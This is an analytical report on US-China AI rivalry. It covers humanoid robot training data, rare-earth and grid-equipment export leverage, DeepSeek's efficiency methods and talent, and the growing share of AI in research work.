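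Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can recognise a tablet and describe what a tray is for. They then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. To make a recording, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer stores the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's next movements. Training adjusts the model until the movements it predicts resemble the operator's.

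Walking and dancing need fewer recordings because developers can train a virtual copy of the robot in a simulator, where it tries a movement millions of times and is rewarded for staying upright. Unitree trains complex movements this way. Simulators reproduce a rigid body on a hard floor quite well, but they are much worse at reproducing soft cables and the grip of a fingertip. This helps explain why a robot that can kickbox may be unable to plug in a charger. At Beijing's humanoid half-marathon in April 2026, some robots ran faster than people, but only 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation.

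Chinese developers have made good progress on narrow models. Galbot, the third-largest maker, has one for grasping, one for navigation and one for shops. In the spring of 2026, MERICS judged that Chinese teams still had no general model for robots and looked to American research for breakthroughs. Many developers are now adding world models, which predict how a scene will change after a movement. Counterpoint Research thinks this could help robots cope with unfamiliar tasks.

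Robot recordings are the scarcest input for training humanoid robots. Chatbot developers could collect much of their text from the internet, but nobody had a reason to record the joint positions and touch signals of robots folding towels. IDC estimates that China has collected tens of thousands of hours of these recordings. If the total is 50,000 hours, 25 operators working full time could have produced it in a year.

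A government could therefore easily pay to gather more data. Large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for start-ups, which could not easily afford so many robots and operators. A centre with 100 robots working two shifts a day could record about 400,000 hours a year, several times the estimated national total. Such centres remain one of the main destinations for new humanoids, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). AgiBot also runs its own facilities, where robots practise in different settings.

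### Whether more robots mean better robots

China's large fleet of humanoids could give it an advantage that chips can't easily replace. More robots in use would produce more recordings, which would improve the models, and better robots would sell in larger numbers. Tesla's plans lend this some support, because they suggest it doesn't think simulation and videos are enough to train robots. Its cars collect data for self-driving, but it has no similar fleet of robots in use, so it intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks.

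But most Chinese humanoids are in places where they collect little useful training data. A robot that repeats the same programmed dance records almost nothing new. Only about 4,000 of the robots in Counterpoint Research's half-year count went to factories and warehouses, where they encounter the problems their makers most need to solve. Tesla's practice fleet would be several times larger, if Tesla builds it. Autonomous robots also mostly record tasks they can already do. To learn from the robots' failures, developers need workers to correct them or show them a better way.

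The data is also scattered across many companies. More than 140 Chinese companies had launched over 330 humanoid models by the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. Data recorded with one robot hand doesn't transfer easily to a hand with fewer fingers or different sensors, and a factory owner may not want cameras sending images of a production line to a supplier. China is leading work on an international standard for humanoid datasets, which could make sharing easier.

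For now, training centres probably help China more than its sales lead does, because their operators can choose which tasks to record and how to vary them. American companies could build similar centres, but they would pay higher wages and, in most cases, more for the robots. This gives China a modest cost advantage. No American or Chinese company has yet shown that a larger fleet produces a clearly better general-purpose robot.

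### Where the chip shortage returns

Today's robot models are small compared with the largest chatbots. OpenVLA, an open model from Stanford and other American institutions, has seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its developers trained it on 64 Nvidia chips in about two weeks. A Chinese robot company can get that much computing power even under export controls, so data and hardware limit the robots more than chips do.

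This could change if developers find ways to replace recordings with computing. Simulating thousands of robots at once takes many chips, as does training a world model on huge collections of video. If these methods work well, American developers could make up for having fewer robots by running more simulations. China's cheap robots and training centres will be worth more if real recordings remain essential. Developers in both countries are trying both methods, so neither country can count on its advantage yet.

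Besides training chips, Chinese makers depend on Nvidia for simulation software and the computers inside robots. MERICS finds that most major makers use Nvidia products. Unitree trains movements in Nvidia's Isaac Lab simulator, and Galbot used Nvidia's Isaac Sim to create artificial examples of hands grasping objects. AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech were among the first customers for Jetson Thor, a computer that runs AI models inside a robot. American export controls had not focused on such modules when MERICS wrote its report, but MERICS warned that this could change as the modules became more powerful.

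If Nvidia's reported halt to sales in China covers Jetson modules, robot makers will have to use up their stocks or switch to Chinese chips. China could make enough chips for them. One for each of the 50,000 humanoids expected this year would amount to about 3% of the number of AI chips Huawei is expected to make, and the modules don't need the high-bandwidth memory that limits Huawei's output. Rewriting the software would be harder, because engineers would have to adapt their models and tools to an unfamiliar system, which could take a small company many months.

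### The warnings of a bubble

In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, counted about 150 humanoid companies and warned that an overcrowded market could lead to overcapacity and squeeze research. The figures give some reason for concern. By the end of 2025, investors had put 73.5 billion yuan (about $11 billion) into robotics and AI for robots, roughly 15 times the revenue of all humanoid makers in the first half of 2026, though some of the investment went to other kinds of robots. Unitree has committed to expanding its capacity to 75,000 humanoids a year, more than the 50,000 to 60,000 that research firms expect to be sold worldwide in 2026.

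Optimists point out that the leading companies are growing quickly and that at least one is profitable. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot's revenue in the first half was almost double its total for 2025. Since the start of the year, Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast for Chinese shipments from 14,000 robots to 50,000. IDC now expects worldwide shipments of more than 750,000 in 2030, which would easily absorb Unitree's new capacity.

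Unitree's profits are good evidence that a company can earn money selling robots to laboratories, schools and entertainers. They are much weaker evidence about whether factories will buy humanoids by the hundred thousand, which the forecasts for 2030 depend on. Some of the current demand also comes from government data-collection centres, which buy robots to help make later robots useful. Those purchases will be hard to sustain if the later robots can't do work that customers will pay for.

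MERICS sees a precedent in electric cars, where many state-supported Chinese companies competed on price and the survivors became strong exporters. But drivers already knew how to use a car, and humanoid makers still have to prove that their robots can do the job. If investors lose patience before then, many suppliers of batteries, sensors and magnets could fall back on orders from carmakers. The teams developing the robots' control models, an area where China is already behind, have no such customers.

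## Rare-earth export controls and grid equipment: supply dependence as bargaining power

The strong magnets in a humanoid robot's joints contain rare earths, and China makes more than 90% of the world's supply. This helps Chinese robot makers and lets Beijing pressure other governments, because it can refuse to export the magnets or the metals in them. China could use that control to bargain for chips or to slow American industry.

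### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says they are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. They are also difficult to separate because they are so alike chemically. Magnets account for about 95% of spending on rare earths. The strongest magnets combine iron and boron with neodymium and praseodymium. Manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium, two of the "heavy" rare earths, so that the magnets stay strong when hot.

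China's share rises at each step of rare-earth magnet production. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets. Its share of magnet manufacturing was about 50% in 2005. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, puts China's refining share for 2025 at 84%.

Chipmaking machines use magnetic motors to position silicon wafers to within a few billionths of a metre, and yttrium coatings protect the inside of machines that etch circuits. Similar coatings keep blades from melting in jet engines and gas turbines, including the turbines that American data centres are ordering. Transformers need copper and special steel but hardly any rare earths, so American dependence on Chinese grid equipment is a separate problem.

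### Two rounds of controls and a truce

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The electronics industry depends on these materials, though they are not rare earths, and China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium.

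On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply, and some carmakers temporarily shut factories. *Divide and Rule* (Evenett, 2026) reports that some manufacturers had only about a week's supply of magnets. Also in April, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher) reports that Washington reversed that decision three months later. By then the two governments had negotiated a 90-day truce to restart mineral exports.

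China's second round of export controls, announced on 9 October 2025, added five elements and extended to goods made outside China. A foreign company would have needed Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. Beijing would have refused most military buyers and considered semiconductor cases one by one. The United States already had a similar rule, which it uses to block sales of foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

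Trump and Xi Jinping reached a one-year truce near Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October rules but kept the April licensing system in force. It also agreed to issue general licences, which let established buyers import a set volume over a year. In return, the United States put off a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

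On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October rules, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A week later Washington announced its limits on renting American chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said the limits violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it also extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban.

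### How strong the link to chips is

The Busan agreement is the best-documented exchange. China suspended its October rules for a year, in return for Washington suspending its blacklist rule for the same period. The blacklist rule affected which companies could buy American technology, but suspending it didn't permit the sale of any advanced AI chips.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the H20 to rare earths, telling Reuters in July 2025 that the resumption of sales to China was part of the trade deal over magnets. But he also argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and Nvidia had been lobbying for sales to resume. In December 2025 Trump announced, without mentioning rare earths, that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

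CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* argues that China's controls have repeatedly deterred the United States from using tariffs, sanctions and export controls. ORF America's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* interprets them as a calibrated response to American restrictions and a warning against new ones. Both are plausible accounts of the general pattern, but neither shows that the controls determined the outcome of a particular chip sale.

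Interpretations of the November extension have even less support. The extension came after Nvidia had brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, following lobbying by Trump. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Beijing might have announced it early to send Trump a message, but the newspaper says there is no evidence that the events were connected. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks China is trying to keep the chip dispute separate from the trade truce while retaining the option to escalate.

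Washington moved against China's use of rented overseas data centres and against smuggling while American companies still depended on Chinese minerals, which suggests that rare earths do not give Beijing a veto over American chip policy. Beijing would have had a strong reason to veto the overseas rental rule, because the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

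Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December. Advocates of a tougher China policy worry that Trump could trade away the new restrictions, according to a New York Times report cited in IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). So far, though, China seems to have used rare earths to win delays and partial concessions. Even if the US conceded fully on Nvidia sales, China would benefit only if Beijing stopped blocking the imports.

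### Who has gone short

China has kept supplying most of the world. In the six months after Busan, it exported 33 million kilograms of magnets, a quarter more than its average for the same months of the previous four years, according to Evenett. Among the main buyers, only the United States received less than average, by 9%. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) reported a larger shortfall by July, with shipments 20% below the 2022 to 2024 average.

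Shipments of rare-earth metals and compounds fell much more. Silverado Policy Accelerator (2026), an American think tank, counted 56 tonnes sent to the United States between May 2025 and February 2026, down 93% from a year earlier. CSIS found a 75% drop for November 2025 to September 2026, to 19.3 tonnes a month, according to IANS. The two counts have similar normal levels, 79 and 77 tonnes a month, so they probably cover similar goods. If so, shipments have recovered somewhat but are still far below normal.

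Yttrium has been especially scarce. China sent the United States 17 tons between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls, according to CSIS. Some aerospace suppliers had to pause production.

American AI has kept growing despite the export controls. One reason may be that chip toolmakers and data centres need only small amounts of rare earths and can outbid almost any other buyer. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, according to the IEA, and they are surely a tiny part of the cost of a chipmaking machine that sells for over $100 million. If supplies from outside China were scarce, carmakers would probably run out before AI companies did.

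A complete cut-off would be far more serious. The IEA estimates that fully enforcing the October rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, almost half of it in the car industry. The actual loss would be smaller because companies would save some of that output. But stopped car plants and shortages of missile parts would put heavy pressure on Washington. Beijing's influence over chip policy depends mainly on that pressure, because it can't easily cut off American AI's supply of rare earths without hitting other industries first.

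### Chinese equipment in American data centres

American data centres also depend on China for electrical equipment. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University told CNBC that China supplies nearly 30% of some types of transformers and switchgear (equipment that controls and disconnects circuits) and more than 40% of US battery imports. Chinese companies also make about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers for data centres.

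Buyers of grid equipment can't easily replace Chinese suppliers. They already wait four or five years for many transformers, and Yew and Wen cite an IEA finding that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Ben Boucher of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates the transformer shortage at 15%. The shortage is worst for units above 100 megavolt-amperes, and data centre developers have turned to Chinese makers for these because they deliver sooner.

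Waiting for a transformer costs a developer far more than any likely tariff. A transformer of that size can supply about 100 megawatts, enough for 40,000 AI chips at 2.5 kilowatts each. At $30,000 per chip, they cost $1.2 billion and lose about $240 million of their value each year over a five-year life. A 50% US tariff on a $5 million transformer would add $2.5 million, which is what the chips lose in about four days. A developer would pay that to avoid a week's delay. An import ban would do much more harm, because the developer couldn't get the transformer by paying more.

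The US government itself is now threatening this supply. On 26 August 2026 Trump signed an executive order that declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment and let the Energy Department restrict purchases. The government fears that foreign equipment could be used to attack the grid. The order could disrupt a trade worth more than $22 billion since 2025, according to *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026). The government is also considering a ban on Chinese data-centre equipment, according to *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026).

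Batteries are more exposed to the order than transformers, according to Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026). Canary Media's *Trump emergency order casts uncertainty over grid battery growth* warns that the order could leave gigawatts of battery projects in legal doubt. This would hinder one of the quickest ways to power American AI, because batteries help data centres cut their demand at peak times.

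Chinese transceivers would also be hard to replace. Nvidia has invested $2 billion in each of two American makers, Lumentum and Coherent, but Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research doubts that Western companies can take over the Chinese firms' volume within 12 to 24 months.

Beijing could make these shortages worse by holding back exports. Its transformer makers would lose little, since they say they earn only a small part of their revenue in the United States (China Daily, *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs*, 2026). But transformers are much weaker bargaining tools than rare earths because several other countries already make them and most American supply doesn't come from China. A Chinese ban would also prove American hawks right and speed up spending on local factories. Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy have each already committed about $1 billion to expansion.

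### How soon other countries could replace China

American imports of rare-earth metals and compounds are still about 75% below normal, so Herndon's *The Rare Earth Pause* was too optimistic in predicting that China's threat would have much less force by November 2026. Gracelin Baskaran of CSIS makes a safer prediction in *China's rare earth clampdown backfired*, where she says China still has leverage but "that leverage will only go down".

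In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide, at its plant in Malaysia. The US government has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth projects. It bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, and guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The guarantee protects the company if Chinese producers cut prices to drive out competitors.

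CSIS expects the American agreements with MP Materials and Lynas to cover much of US defence demand by the end of the decade, but it is unsure about commercial demand, especially for heavy rare earths. The IEA estimates that existing mines and plants outside China, with their planned expansions, would meet only half of non-Chinese demand for mined rare earths in 2035, a quarter for refined rare earths and less than a fifth for magnets. New projects could narrow these gaps, but most of them are mines rather than refineries or magnet plants. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* doubts that most projects will reach full scale before about 2035.

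Money for replacing Chinese supply is easier to find than equipment and know-how. The IEA estimates that replacing it would take about $60 billion over ten years, which is what AI companies would spend on chips for five one-gigawatt data centres at the prices used in the transformer example. But only one company outside China sells the machines for an important step in making heat-resistant magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. China's October rules would also have restricted exports of such technology, so Beijing clearly understands that its rivals lack it.

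Stockpiles could cover the years before new plants open. The IEA puts the net cost of storing a year's worth of exposed imports for all countries outside China at about $200 million, far less than the possible losses. But the stockpiles would be hard to fill, because China is the main seller and its general licences limit how much each customer can buy, so Beijing can stop companies from building up large reserves.

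Japan has the most experience with this problem. In 2010 China informally stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over the Senkaku islands. Japan then financed Lynas, and its manufacturers learned to put dysprosium only on the surface of a magnet, where it is most needed. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020, according to Solís and Tagami in *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy*. Total Japanese demand also fell by 30%. This was a success, but after a decade Japan still bought most of its supply from China. In January 2026 Beijing tightened controls on Japan again.

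The controls have cost Chinese exporters little so far, since their worldwide magnet sales reached a record. They will lose more later if foreign customers keep buying from new suppliers after the dispute ends. According to the IEA, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, so customers already have a reason to look for other suppliers, and companies that can produce these metals elsewhere have a good reason to start.

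### Rare earths against chipmaking machines

The United States and its allies have similar bargaining power over China because they supply chipmaking machines, but restricting those machines does damage more slowly than restricting rare earths. Car factories stopped within weeks of the April rare-earth controls. A Chinese chip factory that can't buy new machines can keep using the ones it has, although it will struggle to expand, make more advanced chips or replace worn parts.

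| | Rare earths and magnets | Advanced chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who depends on whom | US and allies on China | China on the US and allies |
| How soon a cut-off hurts | Weeks | Months to years |
| Partial replacement | US defence needs by about 2030 | Significant Chinese AI chip output in the early 2030s |
| Fuller replacement | About 2035 or later | Late 2030s if the US enforces its controls strictly |

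The AI Futures Project's dates for chips describe chip output, which China could increase without matching every foreign machine. Even so, the United States and its allies will probably replace what they lack before China does. They know the basic chemistry, and Mountain Pass was once the world's leading rare-earth mine. The most advanced lithography machines took ASML and its suppliers decades to develop, and each contains parts that only one or two companies can make. But China has a head start, because it began trying to replace foreign machines years before the United States took rare earths seriously.

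Export controls also become weaker with use, because they push the target country to find alternatives. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, cite research showing that American restrictions pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. China's mineral controls have similarly pushed the American government to seek other sources of minerals.

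If Beijing wants to trade rare earths for chips, it will therefore get the best terms in the next few years. Such a trade could favour China, because a chip keeps working for years after delivery, while a mineral licence has to be renewed. Washington could reduce that imbalance by insisting on enough rare earths to fill a stockpile before it allowed the chips to be exported.

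## DeepSeek and the supply of Chinese researchers

If China can't get enough chips through trade, its researchers may find ways to use fewer. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, is the most famous example. It released a general-purpose model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025, and let anyone download both. R1 writes out its working before it answers, and it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. According to *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), Nvidia lost $600 billion of its market value in one day as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips.

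### How V3 saved compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it consists of many small expert networks and uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. The computation needed for training depends mainly on the parameters in use. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, which took about 31 million hours of chip time, also 11 times V3's 2.8 million. The expert design alone could therefore account for nearly all of the difference in chip time.

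The design works well only if tokens are spread evenly across the experts. When most tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. During training, developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead made an overused expert a little less likely to receive the next tokens, which balanced the load without the penalty.

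They also reduced the memory that a running model needs. A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new one. DeepSeek's earlier V2 model, from May 2024, needed 93% less memory for these results than its predecessor. Together with other changes, this raised the maximum output of the same hardware almost sixfold.

Some of V3's methods were a direct response to export controls. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for China, whose links to other chips are less than half as fast as the H100's. The engineers arranged the work so that the chips exchanged data while they were still calculating, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese research more broadly shifted towards compute-saving methods after the 2022 controls,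 though growing demand for cheap AI may explain part of that shift.

### The $6 million training run

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training V3 by multiplying 2.8 million chip hours by a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives about $5.6 million. The run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the final training run, so it leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and the experiments that produced the methods.

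Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that the true compute cost was closer to half a billion dollars. The AI Futures Project puts it at $1.6 billion, a figure from SemiAnalysis's estimate for all of DeepSeek's servers. Neither figure is for V3 alone, because DeepSeek also used the same servers to train other models and answer users' questions.

The larger figures are more relevant to whether talent can replace compute. Anyone who copies V3's published methods may be able to train a similar model for a few million dollars, but DeepSeek needed a large stock of chips to discover those methods. The AI Futures Project says the company bought many of its chips just before the controls took effect. It also cites comparisons in which American models from the same period offered better performance for their price than R1.

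### DeepSeek and its rivals in late 2026

DeepSeek took 16 months to go from V3 to a preview of V4, according to its release list (2025). V4 runs well on Huawei's chips, but US officials say DeepSeek trained it on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek named the chips it used in its V3 report but not in its V4 report. If the officials are right, China's most admired engineers still needed the best American chips.

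V4 Pro also did worse on outside tests than on DeepSeek's own, which put it about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. By CAISI's scoring, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro was modestly more efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. It was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

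In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which it says beats Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). That claim warrants caution because DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro differed from CAISI's. Both American companies have since released stronger models.

Other Chinese labs have caught up with DeepSeek. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, analysts said it could narrow the gap with the United States to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). On 23 July the British and American governments published a joint test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).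 K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*).

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag may have shrunk a little from its longer-term average of seven months.

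DeepSeek is no longer short of money either. Its second funding round has raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion), led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. That would buy half a million advanced chips at $30,000 each, but no one is allowed to sell them to DeepSeek.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found employers or universities for 201 of them. Of these, 197 had belonged to at least one Chinese institution, and 111 had belonged only to Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever belonged to an American institution, most of them for just one year.

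About a quarter of the people listed on the V3 paper labelled data or worked on business and compliance, which leaves roughly 150 researchers and engineers. DeepSeek's authors were not beginners. Their median citation count was 249, compared with 338 for those listed on OpenAI's o1 report.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. The share who had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions fell slightly to 53.5%. Eighty authors had American ties, or about 30% of those with known careers, up from 24%. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China.

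The study may overstate the researchers' American ties. It takes their career histories from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers, which can confuse people with the same name. It lists Zhenda Xie as spending eight years at UCLA and Optica, an American optics society, but College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Study* reports that the Zhenda Xie at DeepSeek was educated entirely in China. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between the two countries, though he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. Errors like these usually add foreign institutions to a researcher's record, so the share who never left China is probably higher than the study found.

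The study is therefore good evidence that China can train a first-rate AI team at home, but it only includes people who worked on papers for a Chinese company, so it is poor evidence that Chinese researchers in general leave the United States. A study of only Google's Chinese staff would similarly miss the researchers who had returned to China.

### How many researchers China has

The AI Futures Project says China produces twice as many doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected a similar ratio for 2025, with more than 77,000 in China and about 40,000 in the United States. Excluding foreign students, the ratio would be more than three to one. But most of these graduates don't work on AI, and DeepSeek's V3 team was only about 150 people, so the number of exceptional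 researchers probably matters more than the total number of graduates.

The best-known count of leading AI researchers comes from MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. The group looked at researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022.

| Leading AI researchers, 2022 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20%, by country of first degree | 47% | 18% |
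| Top 20%, by country of work | 28% | 42% |
| Top 2%, by country of first degree | 26% | 28% |
| Top 2%, by country of work | 12% | 57% |

China educated far more of these researchers than the United States did, but fewer of them worked in China than in the United States. The share of the top 20% working in China was rising quickly, from only 11% in 2019. The count is now four years old, and it misses researchers at companies that no longer publish much.

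Most of the growth probably came from researchers who stayed in China, since most of those already in America have remained there. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still did. Some prominent researchers have since returned to China, including Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025.

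American visa policy could send more Chinese researchers home. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. President Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, which left universities unsure what the policy was. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. A large AI lab can easily pay that for a star researcher, but a university or start-up often can't.

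China has tried to attract researchers and to keep them. It introduced a visa for young foreign scientists in October 2025. Earlier that year, press reports said that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports and that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. In April 2026 Beijing blocked Meta from buying Manus, a Chinese AI start-up. China's Commerce Ministry has since proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier models abroad. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that some experts think the real purpose is to prevent similar sales.

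Travel limits may keep researchers from leaving China, but they also make moving there less attractive to researchers abroad who might later want to leave. They could also deprive Chinese labs of some of the informal contacts through which new methods spread.

### Why the AI Futures Project thinks talent won't be enough

The AI Futures Project accepts that better algorithms can make up for less compute, but it gives three reasons why China's researchers still won't close the gap.

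New methods spread quickly. A rival can learn a lot by using a model and reading the papers about it, and can hire the researchers who built it. Governments could impose tighter security, but many researchers would quit if they had to work without phones on a military base. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also argues that leads in AI don't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them with many more chips. But the spread of methods also helps explain why Chinese models are only months behind, so it limits America's lead as well as any lead China might gain.

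The United States also recruits from the whole world. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was born in Russia and grew up in Israel. The group doesn't know which country has better talent after accounting for immigration, but for the sake of argument it assumes that China will eventually have a two- to fourfold advantage.

Its third reason is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. The group modelled a future in which AI systems as productive as the best human researchers increase research talent 1,000-fold. Progress became only 25 times faster, because the new researchers had to share the same chips. The group concludes that on this scale, a two- to fourfold advantage in talent "barely even registers". It adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

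*The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes a similar problem in weather forecasting in the 1950s. A group at Tokyo University did excellent early work on computer forecasts, but Japan's weather agency couldn't buy a suitable computer until 1959, and almost a dozen of the group's students left for American universities. Sweden, by contrast, built its own computer after the United States signalled that it would restrict exports. A meteorologist who had returned from America used it to start a forecasting service before the United States had one. Although a small country could build a leading computer in 1953, no country can make an advanced AI chip on its own today.

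### What two to four times the talent would be worth

A simple way to test the AI Futures Project's conclusion is to assume that the speed of progress equals talent raised to a fixed power. If 1,000 times the talent gives 25 times the speed, the exponent is log 25 / log 1,000, or about 0.47. Twice the talent would then make progress 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent would make it 1.9 times as fast.

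A country moving 1.4 times as fast as its rival would gain almost five months on it each year, and at 1.9 times it would gain about 11. China is currently three to eight months behind, so with equal compute it could catch up in a year or two.

But China doesn't have equal compute. Suppose the exponents are 0.53 for compute and 0.47 for talent, so that doubling both doubles the speed. With a seventh of America's compute and twice the talent, China would advance about half as fast as the United States. With four times the talent, it would advance about two-thirds as fast, and it would need about nine times the talent to keep up. These estimates are rough because they treat all compute as if it went to research.

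There are good reasons to think that the gain from extra talent would be smaller than the formula suggests:

- The 1,000-fold increase consists of researchers as good as Sutskever, while most extra doctorates would go to people who are merely competent.
- China's researchers already have fewer chips each, so they would run out of compute for experiments sooner.
- The 25-fold figure covers progress in algorithms, and part of AI progress comes from simply using more chips.

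OpenAI's budget also suggests a smaller gain. In a standard economic model, a company that spends sensibly gives each input a share of its budget equal to that input's exponent. OpenAI spends one dollar on staff for every six on compute, so the exponent for staff would be one-seventh, and four times the talent would make progress only 1.2 times as fast. This estimate is probably too low, because much of OpenAI's compute is used to serve customers rather than to test research ideas.

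There are also reasons to expect a larger gain. The shortage of compute should get worse as more researchers share the same chips, so the first doubling of talent should help more than the tenth. A formula fitted only to the 1,000-fold case spreads the gain evenly over all ten doublings, so it understates the gain from the first two. Some valuable ideas also need few chips to test, including many of the engineering improvements that DeepSeek is good at.

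The AI Futures Project's hardest assumption to defend is that China has two to four times more talent than the United States. In MacroPolo's 2022 count, the United States employed one and a half times as many of the top 20% of researchers as China, and almost five times as many of the top 2%. China's share has probably risen since, but it would have to rise much more to reach even the lower end of that range.

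### When AI does more of the research

A lead in human researchers will be worth less as AI models take over more of their work. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also writes more than 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

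Writing code is easier to automate than deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested the latter by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

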